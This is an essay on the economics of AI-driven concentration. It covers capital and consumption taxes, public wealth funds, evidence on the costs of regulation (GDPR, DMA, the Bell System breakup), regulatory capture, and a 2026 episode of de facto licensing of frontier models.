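Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* says he may also want political goodwill or government contracts. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Whatever the companies' motives, a government that owns part of a company has a financial reason to protect it.

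### Why a capital tax may cost more in an automated economy

Today, most long-run growth comes from technology that makes workers more productive. If a tax on capital discourages investment, the economy ends up smaller than it would have been, but its growth rate eventually recovers. In a simple model in which 30% of income goes to owners of capital, a 30% tax on capital income lowers output by about 14% in the long run.

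If output depends on capital alone, investment drives growth, so the tax permanently lowers the growth rate:

g = (r(1 − τ) − ρ)/θ

Here g is the economy's yearly growth rate, r is the return on capital after wear and tear, and τ is the tax rate on that return. People's impatience is ρ, the extra return they need each year to put off spending, and θ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. If θ is high, a better return does little to make people save more.

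With r = 10%, ρ = 2% and θ = 2, the economy grows by 4% a year without the tax. A 30% tax cuts growth to 2.5%. Output is about 14% lower after a decade, and after 50 years it is less than half of what it would have been.

But in a fully automated economy, someone who owns nothing and receives no transfers gets nothing, however fast output grows. For that person, the question is how high the tax should be. A 15% tax would allow growth of 3.25%, but it would raise half as much as the 30% tax at first and take about 95 years to catch up. Only the distant descendants of people alive today would receive more from the lower tax.

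### The classic case against taxing capital

In 1976 the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under standard assumptions, a government does best to tax wages and leave savings alone. A tax on the return to saving is in effect a tax on spending later, because anyone who spends the money today avoids it. At 5% a year, $100 of savings grows to $432 in 30 years. A 30% tax on each year's return reduces this by 35%, to $281. Over 60 years the loss is 58%.

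Hemel (2024) observes in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* that this result describes the "beginning of history", before anyone has saved or inherited anything. The economist Stanley Fischer showed in 1980 that the best tax rate at the "end of history", after people have made all their saving decisions, would be 100%, because the tax could no longer change those decisions. Real governments are somewhere in the middle. Ideally, they would tax existing fortunes once and promise never to do it again, but savers would have little reason to believe them. After a 50% tax on AI shares, for example, investors would worry about another one.

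Hemel answers that a government should consider what savers expect as well as today's tax rate. Low taxes may not reassure investors if they let inequality grow until voters demand a large-scale seizure of wealth. If capital earns 10% a year, a steady 30% tax on that return leaves investors with 7%. With no tax but a 4% chance each year of losing everything, their average return is 5.6%. A moderate tax that investors expect to last could therefore encourage more investment than a zero rate they don't expect to last.

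### Taxing spending, and later AI itself

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask what should replace taxes on wages as machines take over work. In their model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the capital share is 40%, and under 10% when it is 90%. American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of output. Taxes on labour alone could not raise that much once the capital share passed about 71%.

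Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption while people still do most of the spending. A 25% tax on purchases takes a fifth of whatever people have to spend. The saver with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or wait 30 years for the money to grow to $432 and buy $346 worth. The tax takes the same fraction either way, so it gives nobody a reason to spend sooner. It also falls on existing fortunes when their owners spend them.

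For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing the AI services that households buy but not the chips, robots and AI that businesses use for production. A tax on production equipment discourages investment. It could encourage inventors to build tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but Korinek and Lockwood expect this benefit to disappear once labour has lost most of its value.

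A billionaire who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax. Trammell and Patel point out that ownership could become completely concentrated even in a capital-only economy, where a flat consumption tax does not distort saving. Korinek and Lockwood foresee a related problem if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest most of the economy's output, and in that case they would tax AI capital directly.

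In their simplest model, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at about 4% a year. The tax is on the capital itself, so if AI capital earned 10% a year, the tax would take more than two fifths of that income. In one of their examples, with faster growth and people less willing to postpone spending, the best rate rises to about 11%. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

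### Taxing rents and land

A tax on rent does much less damage, because rent is income beyond what the owner needs to keep investing. The family in the earlier example earns an ordinary return of $5 million and a monopoly profit of $7 million from its robots. A 50% tax on the monopoly profit leaves the family with $8.5 million, which is still more than the $5 million it could earn elsewhere, so it keeps the robots running.

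In practice, rent is hard to tell from the reward for taking a risk. Suppose ten start-ups each invest $1 billion. Nine fail, and the tenth earns $12 billion. Its $11 billion profit looks like rent, but a 50% tax on it would leave the investors as a group with $6.5 billion from the $10 billion they put in, so few would invest again.

The government can avoid this by sharing the losses too. If it refunds half of every start-up's investment and takes half of the winner's earnings, the investors put in $5 billion and get back $6 billion, the same 20% return as without the tax. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% in roughly this way, and companies still look for oil there. But an AI company, unlike an oil field, can move to another country.

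Owners cannot move land to avoid a tax, and taxing land does not reduce its supply. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources, including land but not the extra value of city locations, earn at most about 5% of the world's income. In a country of 340 million people with an output of $40 trillion, a tax that took that whole share would raise about $5,900 per person. This would fund a useful basic income but leave the other 95% of income untouched, so it could not stop the largest fortunes from growing.

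### What a public fund could pay

Suppose the same country has a capital share of 30% and a public fund that owns 10% of all capital. Capital earns $12 trillion a year, so the fund receives $1.2 trillion, or about $3,500 per person. If AI triples output and doubles the capital share to 60%, the fund's income rises to about $21,000 per person. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance, since the fund would pay the most when wages made up the smallest share of income.

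A fund that paid out all its income would not keep its 10% share for long, because its machines would wear out while the rest of the economy's capital kept growing. Even if the $1.2 trillion already allows for wear and tear, a fund earning 10% in an economy growing by 4% would need to reinvest two fifths of its income to keep its share. That would cut the first payment from $3,500 to about $2,100.

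The government also has to acquire the shares. If capital is worth three times output, buying a tenth of it would cost $12 trillion. Buying early helps only if the gains from AI exceed what investors expect, because share prices already reflect expected gains. Taking the shares as a tax avoids the purchase price but raises Hemel's problem of what investors will expect next.

A fund also cannot replace competition policy. In the earlier example with a straight-line demand curve, a public that owned the entire AI monopoly would receive the monopoly's profit as well as the buyers' surplus, but the total would still be a quarter less than under competition. The fund would lose money whenever a competition authority lowered its companies' prices.

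### Income without control

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution reserves at least a quarter of mineral royalties for the fund and protects its capital, but it does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state supreme court upheld the decision. The fund holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Most of what the state withdraws from the fund now goes to public services. The dividend's survival suggests that voters will defend a payment they can see, but politicians decide how large it is.

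Norway's government puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad. It aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, about 3% a year, and does so through the ordinary budget rather than by sending cheques to citizens, so Parliament controls the money. The fund has little control over the companies it invests in, because it may hold no more than 10% of any company's voting shares and usually holds far less. It voted against Elon Musk's pay at Tesla in 2024 and 2025 and lost both times.

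Ownership can also make a government more cautious. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, after the government warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large technology companies.

A public fund could hold non-voting shares in AI companies, and the shares would rise in value with the companies. But the voting shareholders could reinvest the profits indefinitely instead of paying dividends, and the fund would then have to sell shares to make its payments.

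Sanders's bill would give the public fund voting shares. With half the votes, the fund could block a decision but would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate them from names that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them, so the public would have only indirect control, through elections. If each of 340 million people voted their own shares instead, almost nobody would have much reason to study the company's decisions.

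Individual accounts are harder for a government to cut, but people can spend them. Someone who sells their shares to pay a hospital bill gives up the income from those shares for good. Trammell and Patel suggest that a fully automated economy might need a limit on how quickly people can spend their assets.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information form organisations to negotiate with AI companies over pay and how the companies use their work. Unlike people living on a dividend, these producers could withhold something the companies need. This would work only while AI developers still needed new information from people, and governments might have to change antitrust law to allow such bargaining.

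### When capital can move abroad

If one country taxes capital, investors can build their next data centre somewhere else. Trammell and Patel expect this to become easier with automation, because a robot factory does not need a skilled local workforce. Investors can also move sooner when their equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly.

They give the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. It takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other if the return is 5%, and a year if the return is 100%.

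A worldwide tax would prevent this, but it would be hard to enforce. Tax havens are easy to punish today because their economies are small. In 2010, for example, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But in an automated world, a haven that attracted enough robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

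Governments have already struggled to agree on a much smaller tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals, which include most of the largest AI companies, from its main provisions.

Taxes on consumption and land are much harder to avoid. France can still charge sales tax when a French household buys AI services from a data centre in the Gulf. A country acting alone could use this revenue to buy shares in AI companies around the world, much as Norway used its oil money to buy shares in foreign companies. Its citizens would own part of the industry even if none of the companies were based there, but they would have no say over how other governments taxed those companies.

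## How much abundance do such rules cost?

A planning law that delays a power station by five years makes electricity scarcer without dispersing economic power. A rule that makes a cloud company sell computing to its rivals on fair terms disperses economic power and may or may not reduce supply. A government could repeal the first kind of rule, add the second, and end up with more abundance and less concentration. How much dispersing power reduces abundance is therefore a separate question from how much regulation in general reduces it.

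### Removing some rules while adding others

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued for tighter rules on the most powerful AI models and looser rules on what AI helps to invent.

Developers would have to let a qualified outside body test any model that exceeds a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. These safety rules would give public authorities a check on some very powerful companies, but would not lower any company's market share.

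For medicines, Amodei worries more about delay. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval system, which was designed on the assumption that most candidates will fail. Suppose an agency can handle 100 candidates a year and AI raises the number of applications to 300. The backlog grows by 200 a year, so after five years a new application would wait a decade for review. Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, or simulated comparison groups in place of some patients. Faster approval would save lives if the new drugs work as well as he expects, but people could die if the predictions are wrong.

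He also thinks the usual argument against redistribution will weaken. Governments have had to treat growth as fragile, but powerful AI could make it fast and robust while leaving many people without work. He would therefore accept some inefficiency from wage insurance or tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. His argument depends on a forecast, and even if growth becomes fast, a rule could still slow it.

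Amodei has a commercial interest in these proposals. Anthropic sells models that drug companies could use, published its own testing bill alongside the essay, and promised the bill substantial financial backing. But some of his proposals could hurt the company. The government could block Anthropic's releases too, and he suggests taxing "relevant companies" to pay for a basic income. He also admits, based on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety rules, that 95% of the work of complying can go to requirements that turn out to matter very little.

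In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend holding off on heavy rules for now. They cite nuclear power, where they think excessive regulation deprived the world of a lot of cheap, clean electricity, and a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, so that governments can regulate well if they need to. This would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation.

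Their approach suits dangers that nobody yet understands, but it is less suited to market power because a company can entrench itself while the government prepares. The American cases against Google and Meta each took about five years.

### A French rule that starts at 50 employees

Few researchers have measured how a rule affects growth. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen did so for French labour law in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and take on several other duties. About three times as many firms have 40 to 45 employees as have 50 to 55, and many firms therefore seem to stay below the threshold to avoid these duties.

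Aghion and colleagues tested whether firms also avoid innovating. They studied how 20,640 exporting manufacturers responded when demand in their foreign markets rose for reasons outside their control. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents, but the response was much weaker among firms with 45 to 49 employees.

They then built a model of the whole economy around these results. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on the profits of firms above the threshold. The rules reduce innovation by 5.7% and lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%, a loss equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption.

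A small tax on profit can consume a large share of what a firm gains by growing past the threshold. Suppose a firm with 49 employees makes $1 million a year, and an invention would add $100,000 but require hiring one more person. The firm would then pay 2.6% of its whole $1.1 million profit, or $28,600, which is more than a quarter of the gain. A firm with 80 employees already pays the tax on its existing profit, so the same invention would raise its tax by only $2,600.

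The growth figure is much less certain than the behaviour near the threshold, because it extrapolates from fairly small firms to a whole economy. Other methods put the implied tax at between 1% and 5%. The loss was confined to minor patents. Firms near the threshold seem to have skipped small improvements but still pursued inventions big enough to justify growing well past 50 employees.

French labour law probably matters little to AI developers, some of which earn hundreds of millions of dollars with only a few staff. But thresholds matter a great deal. Under the Sanders bill, a company whose AI revenue rose from $199 million to $200 million would have to hand over half its shares. A developer could avoid Amodei's tests by training a model with slightly less computing than the amount that triggers them. A charge that rises gradually with size would give firms less reason to stop growing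 at a particular point.

### What a privacy law did to small firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how firms use personal data. It aims to protect privacy rather than promote competition, but it provides the most detailed evidence of how a broad digital rule affects new firms.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. The fall was about 30% for firms up to three years old and 31% for firms that rely heavily on data.

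A fall in one region relative to another can exaggerate the loss to the world. If Europe and America each had 100 deals and 13 moved from Europe to America, Europe would have 87 and America 113. Europe would then have 23% fewer deals than America, though no deals would be lost overall. However, the three economists found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the United States, so deals moving to America are probably not the main explanation. Some effects were smaller in the second six months, and the data stop before the end of the first year.

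In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead funding rounds in Europe or to invest there alone. ITIF (2025), a think tank, estimates that American venture investment in the EU fell by 13%. Start-ups may lose advice and contacts as well as money when a foreign investor stays away.

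The largest estimates are for phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47%. In the paper's model, consumer surplus from apps eventually falls by 32%.

Almost all of that loss comes from apps that were never launched, since the apps that disappeared had an average of only 3.3% of total use. About five of every 100 new apps reach 100,000 installations within a year. If developers could not tell in advance which ones would, a 47% fall in launches should have reduced the number of these hits by about 47% too. The number fell by 40%, so developers had some idea of which apps to drop. The 32% estimate assumes they had none, so it is probably somewhat too high.

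It is also hard to prove that the GDPR caused the fall. The law affected apps almost everywhere, leaving no unaffected region for comparison. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues rely on the timing and on which apps left. Apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave within three months, and new launches also fell in Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

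The GDPR also helped the largest companies for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as placing advertisements and counting visitors. One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration among suppliers was 17% higher, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018, both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the measures may have recovered partly because websites had stopped worrying about enforcement.

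These findings are a reason for caution about any AI rule that applies to every developer, however small, but they are a poor guide to the cost of competition rules aimed at a few very large companies. For example, a rule that makes Google open Android to rival assistants imposes no compliance costs on start-ups and may bring them customers.

### Measuring the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is much closer to the competition rules proposed for AI, but many of those who have assessed it have a stake in the result.

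The most quoted cost estimate comes from a study that Carmelo Cennamo, one of its co-authors, presented at an event held by CCIA, a technology trade association. It estimates that European businesses lose up to €114 billion in revenue a year, an average of 0.64% of turnover in the sectors it covers and as much as 3.6% in some. CCIA Europe (2025) called this a cost to "the broader EU economy" and demanded "a serious rethink" of the Act.

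Lost turnover overstates lost output. If a shop buys a coat from its supplier for €70 and sells it for €100, total turnover is €170 but output is only €100, because the shop's price already includes the supplier's €70. The €114 billion is also the top of the range.

Washington Examiner's *EU regulation fails to provide economic benefits for consumers, study shows* (2025) reports that Apple's commissions fell by 10 percentage points, but that a study Apple commissioned from the consultancy Analysis Group found very little evidence of benefits for consumers. Apple has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, because the developer of a €10 app could keep the extra €1 and leave the price unchanged. Income would still move from one very large company to many smaller ones, so the rule could disperse economic power without lowering prices.

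Other research has similar backing. The Software & Information Industry Association paid for Oxford Economics' *Exploring the economic impact of regulation in digital markets* (2025). CERRE's *Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact* (2026) discusses how to measure the Act's effects. It lists Amazon, Apple and Google among the members that provided support or input, but it also lists Mozilla and DuckDuckGo, which compete with them, and several regulators.

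The European Commission also has a stake, because it enforces the Act. *European Commission publishes first review of the DMA* (Munch, 2026) reports that the Commission found the Act "fit for purpose" in April 2026, partly because Europeans can now move their data between services and choose between search engines. The value of these options depends on how many people use them and whether prices or quality improve as a result. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether the DMA's benefits exceed its costs.

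### When competition helps innovation

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition speeds up innovation. In 1942 Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with market power drive progress, because they can pay for research and expect to profit from it. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because the profits from a new product partly replace those the monopolist already earns.

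The earlier example with demand of P = 100 − Q shows both effects. A monopolist earned 400 with the old technology and 2,025 with AI, so it would gain 1,625 by inventing the AI. A newcomer with an exclusive right to the same invention would go from earning nothing to earning 2,025. If the research cost 1,800, only the newcomer would do it.

That is Arrow's case, and it depends on the newcomer having an exclusive right to the invention. If rivals could copy the invention halfway through its useful life, the newcomer would earn only about 1,010 and, as Schumpeter's argument implies, would not do the research either.

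A monopolist has more reason to innovate when a newcomer might enter its market. If it expects the newcomer to make the invention first, it stands to lose its 400 as well, so inventing first is worth the full 2,025 to it. A competition rule can therefore speed up innovation by making entry possible, even if the monopolist remains the largest firm.

In 2005 Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt and three co-authors combined the two arguments in a theory that distinguishes industries where firms are evenly matched from those where one firm is ahead. Suppose two evenly matched firms each earn $40 million a year, and either could earn $100 million by innovating and pulling ahead, a gain of $60 million. If stronger competition cuts the profit of evenly matched firms to $10 million, the gain rises to $90 million, so they try harder to innovate. For a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing, the same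 change cuts the reward for catching up from $40 million to $10 million, so it may give up.

Extra competition increases innovation when competition is weak, because more industries then have evenly matched firms, but reduces it when competition is already strong, because more industries then have a leader and discouraged followers. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, in an upside-down U. Aghion and co-authors found this pattern among British companies between 1973 and 1994, but Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relationship among American ones, so the pattern does not hold everywhere. Nobody has measured where the AI industry would sit on the curve.

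The theory suggests treating the layers of the AI industry differently. Leading model developers are closely matched and already compete hard, so a rule that made their models easier to copy could leave them too little profit to pay for the next ones. A firm that controls chips or computing and faces little threat of entry is more like Arrow's monopolist, which has less reason to innovate because it already earns secure profits.

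Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that early intervention would do harm even in cloud computing. In his view, partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI let each side do what it does best, with the cloud company supplying money and computing and the developer supplying research. He thinks these deals make it easier for new developers to enter, because developers usually work with more than one cloud company. He also points out that Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable, before rivals overtook them.

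Nokia and BlackBerry lost their lead because Apple and Google could reach customers without their permission. Whether a rival can do the same in AI depends on the layer of the AI stack.

### What happened when the United States opened up Bell

The best evidence that competition rules can increase innovation comes from the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network. It owned local and long-distance lines, the equipment maker Western Electric, and Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. The government intervened twice, with different results.

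In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied how other companies used these 7,820 patents. They compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents owned by other firms. According to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1956 and then diverged.

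Citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% over the first five years. They rose by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but by only about 6% among large, old companies. Watzinger and colleagues value the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion in today's money.

None of the increase came in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now use Bell's technology to build a telephone, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. An open-weight model likewise gives an AI start-up the technology but no route to users if a phone maker or a dominant shopping site blocks the start-up's agent.

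In 1984 the government separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in Bell's technologies with patents in similar technologies where Bell had not been active. Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% (margin of error 7% to 31%), or 1,065 patents a year. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm, in 1982 and 58% in 1986.

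Bell's successor companies filed 24% fewer patents, but the number of their most important patents did not fall, and other firms' gains far outweighed the loss. Research spending in the industry also rose, so companies were not just filing more patents for the same work. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase of 14.9% in oil technology after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

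American regulators spent more than 60 years trying to make Bell treat its rivals fairly, but innovation increased further only after Bell's breakup removed its reason to favour its own equipment business. This is the best historical argument for separating cloud companies from model developers rather than supervising them.

But Bell had over 85% of local telephone service, and its customers could not switch to another company. Amazon has 28% of the cloud market, and moving to another provider is expensive but possible. Rival developers of AI models already innovate quickly, so a break-up there would release less suppressed innovation. The comparison with Bell is closer for a company that controls an input with no good substitute, such as the most advanced chips.

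The 1956 decree is also a poor precedent for forcing AI developers to share their best models. It covered only existing patents, and Bell had a regulated telephone business that would keep paying for research. An AI developer that lost control of one model would expect to lose control of the next, and its investors might stop funding it. Watzinger and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, compulsory licensing can discourage innovation because it lets rivals replace market leaders sooner.

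Patents are an imperfect measure. They record inventions but not how much better or cheaper products became, and AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a 19% rise in patents does not mean that growth rose by 19%.

### A lower level or slower growth

A rule can reduce output by a fixed share or slow its growth. The two losses can look alike in the first year, but the loss from slower growth compounds.

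Suppose an economy grows by 10% a year and a rule lowers its output once by 5%. Output returns to its earlier level in just over six months. At 2% growth, this would take about two and a half years. In both cases the economy stays 5% below the path it would otherwise have followed. Even if the DMA lowered Europe's output by 0.64%, an economy growing by 10% a year would make that up in less than a month.

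If the rule cuts annual growth from 10% to 9%, output will be 9% lower after 10 years than it would have been without the rule, and 24% lower after 30.

The public may still gain if the rule gives it a larger share of output. The table starts with an output of 100 and shows the public's income if each rule raises that share from 40% to 50%.

| Year | No rule | Rule that lowers output by 5% once | Rule that cuts growth to 9% |
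|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 47.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 104 | 123 | 118 |
| 20 | 269 | 320 | 280 |
| 30 | 698 | 829 | 663 |
| 40 | 1,810 | 2,150 | 1,570 |

With the first rule, the public is permanently 19% better off. With the second, its yearly income is higher than it would be without the rule for about 24 years, then falls further behind every year. Its total income since the start stays ahead for about 34 years. When yearly income falls behind, it is already about ten times its starting level with or without the rule, so someone who cares mainly about everyone having enough might accept the loss.

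The number of years for which the public's income is ahead is

ln(new share / old share) / ln((1 + old growth) / (1 + new growth))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a rule that costs as much as the French labour laws, with growth falling from 1.72% to 1.62%, the same increase in the public's share would keep it ahead for about 227 years. But an AI economy might lose the same proportion of its growth instead of the same tenth of a percentage point. If growth fell by 5.7% of its value, from 10% to 9.43%, the public would be ahead for about 43 years.

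This arithmetic supports only part of Amodei's claim about growth. Fast growth makes a one-off percentage loss easier to bear, but it also makes a delay cost more output. Delaying the whole economy by six months costs 1% of output when growth is 2% a year, and 4.7% when growth is 10%. A safety test of fixed length would delay only the products that depend on the new model and would not slow growth afterwards. An approval system whose queue gets longer every year would keep slowing growth.

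Whether a rule lowers the level of output or its growth rate therefore matters more than its cost in the first year. Lawyers' fees, the expense of moving data and a one-off loss of economies of scale mostly affect the level. Rules that discourage research or keep new firms out are more likely to affect growth, which is why the loss of apps after the GDPR is more worrying than the paperwork. Opening a closed market could raise growth, as the Bell break-up may have done in telecommunications, and there would then be no trade-off between abundance and dispersed power. Taxes on capital are the hardest case, because in a highly automated economy they could slow growth for as long as they last.

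An expiry date can limit the damage. If a rule cut growth from 10% to 9% for five years and then ended, output would stay about 4.5% below its original path, but the percentage gap would stop growing. Firms that entered the market under the rule might survive after it expired. Winter and Bullock warn, however, that regulation is hard to undo once a government has committed to it, so lawmakers would need to write the expiry date into the original law.

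## Can rules against concentration end up concentrating power?

A rule that slows growth may still be worth having if it keeps power dispersed. But some rules instead strengthen the largest firms or the officials who supervise them. Compliance costs can drive out small firms, large firms can gain influence over the regulator, and a government strong enough to restrain AI companies can use that strength for its own ends.

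### Compliance costs that only large firms can afford

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer, whatever its size, $20 million a year in testing, reports and legal fees, and every developer has a profit margin of 15%.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | $15 million | −$5 million |
| $500 million | 4% | $75 million | $55 million |
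| $20 billion | 0.1% | $3 billion | $2.98 billion |

The smallest developer now makes a loss, and the largest may gain. If the smallest would otherwise have taken 1% of the largest's customers, its closure lets the largest keep $200 million in sales and $30 million in profit, more than the rule costs it. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing AI models could become a "competitive moat" around established firms.

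The size of this barrier depends on what else a newcomer has to pay. Another $20 million would hardly deter a company about to spend $1 billion training a frontier model, but it would stop a ten-person start-up that adapts an open-weight model for dentists. The EU's privacy law, which applied to firms of every size, raised concentration among websites' suppliers, though mostly for less than a year. Rules that bind only a few dominant platforms, like the Digital Markets Act, don't put this burden on start-ups.

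### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want, including rules that keep out new competitors, because each customer loses too little to fight it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states and had not approved any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

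Capture of the airline industry's regulator lasted for decades but then ended, which doesn't fit the theory so well. In 1978 Congress opened the industry to new airlines, although most of the large ones had opposed the change, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers.

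Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" account of regulation to AI in a 2023 essay for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and AI executives who would profit from less competition as the bootleggers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks then grew much larger.

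Andreessen has an interest in the outcome too. His firm invests in AI start-ups, including the open-weight developer Mistral, and he is a major donor to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation.

Dodd-Frank is also weaker evidence than he suggests. Some of the largest banks had grown by buying failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed. Very few new banks opened after 2010, as his argument would predict. But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated that at least three quarters of the decline in new banks would have happened without new regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak.

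### How a voluntary scheme came to look like licensing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on security tests for the most capable AI models. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the order covers. Developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they can select with the government. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

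Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has powerful hacking abilities, and Fable 5 is a version with safeguards for general use. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

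According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials had described only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a workaround. The government had not restricted those models.

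Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". The government lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June and reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July. It finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in October. That month, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the result as de facto licensing.

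No law requires approval, but a developer that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's best product has good reason to ask first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June, from the other side of American politics.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but warns mainly about secrecy. Under unpublished rules, officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay a developer that competes with a company the president's family has invested in. The James Madison Institute adds that an administration could demand concessions in return for approval, including limits on the content a model may produce.

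Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order was part of that dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had provoked the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the government's evidence.

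Either way, the episode fits the fear of an overly powerful state better than it fits Stigler's theory. Anthropic lost its best products for 18 days, which would have been very unlikely if it had captured its regulator, though David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". The Commerce Department relied on existing export law, not competition policy, so a government can have this much power over AI companies without ever passing a rule against concentration.

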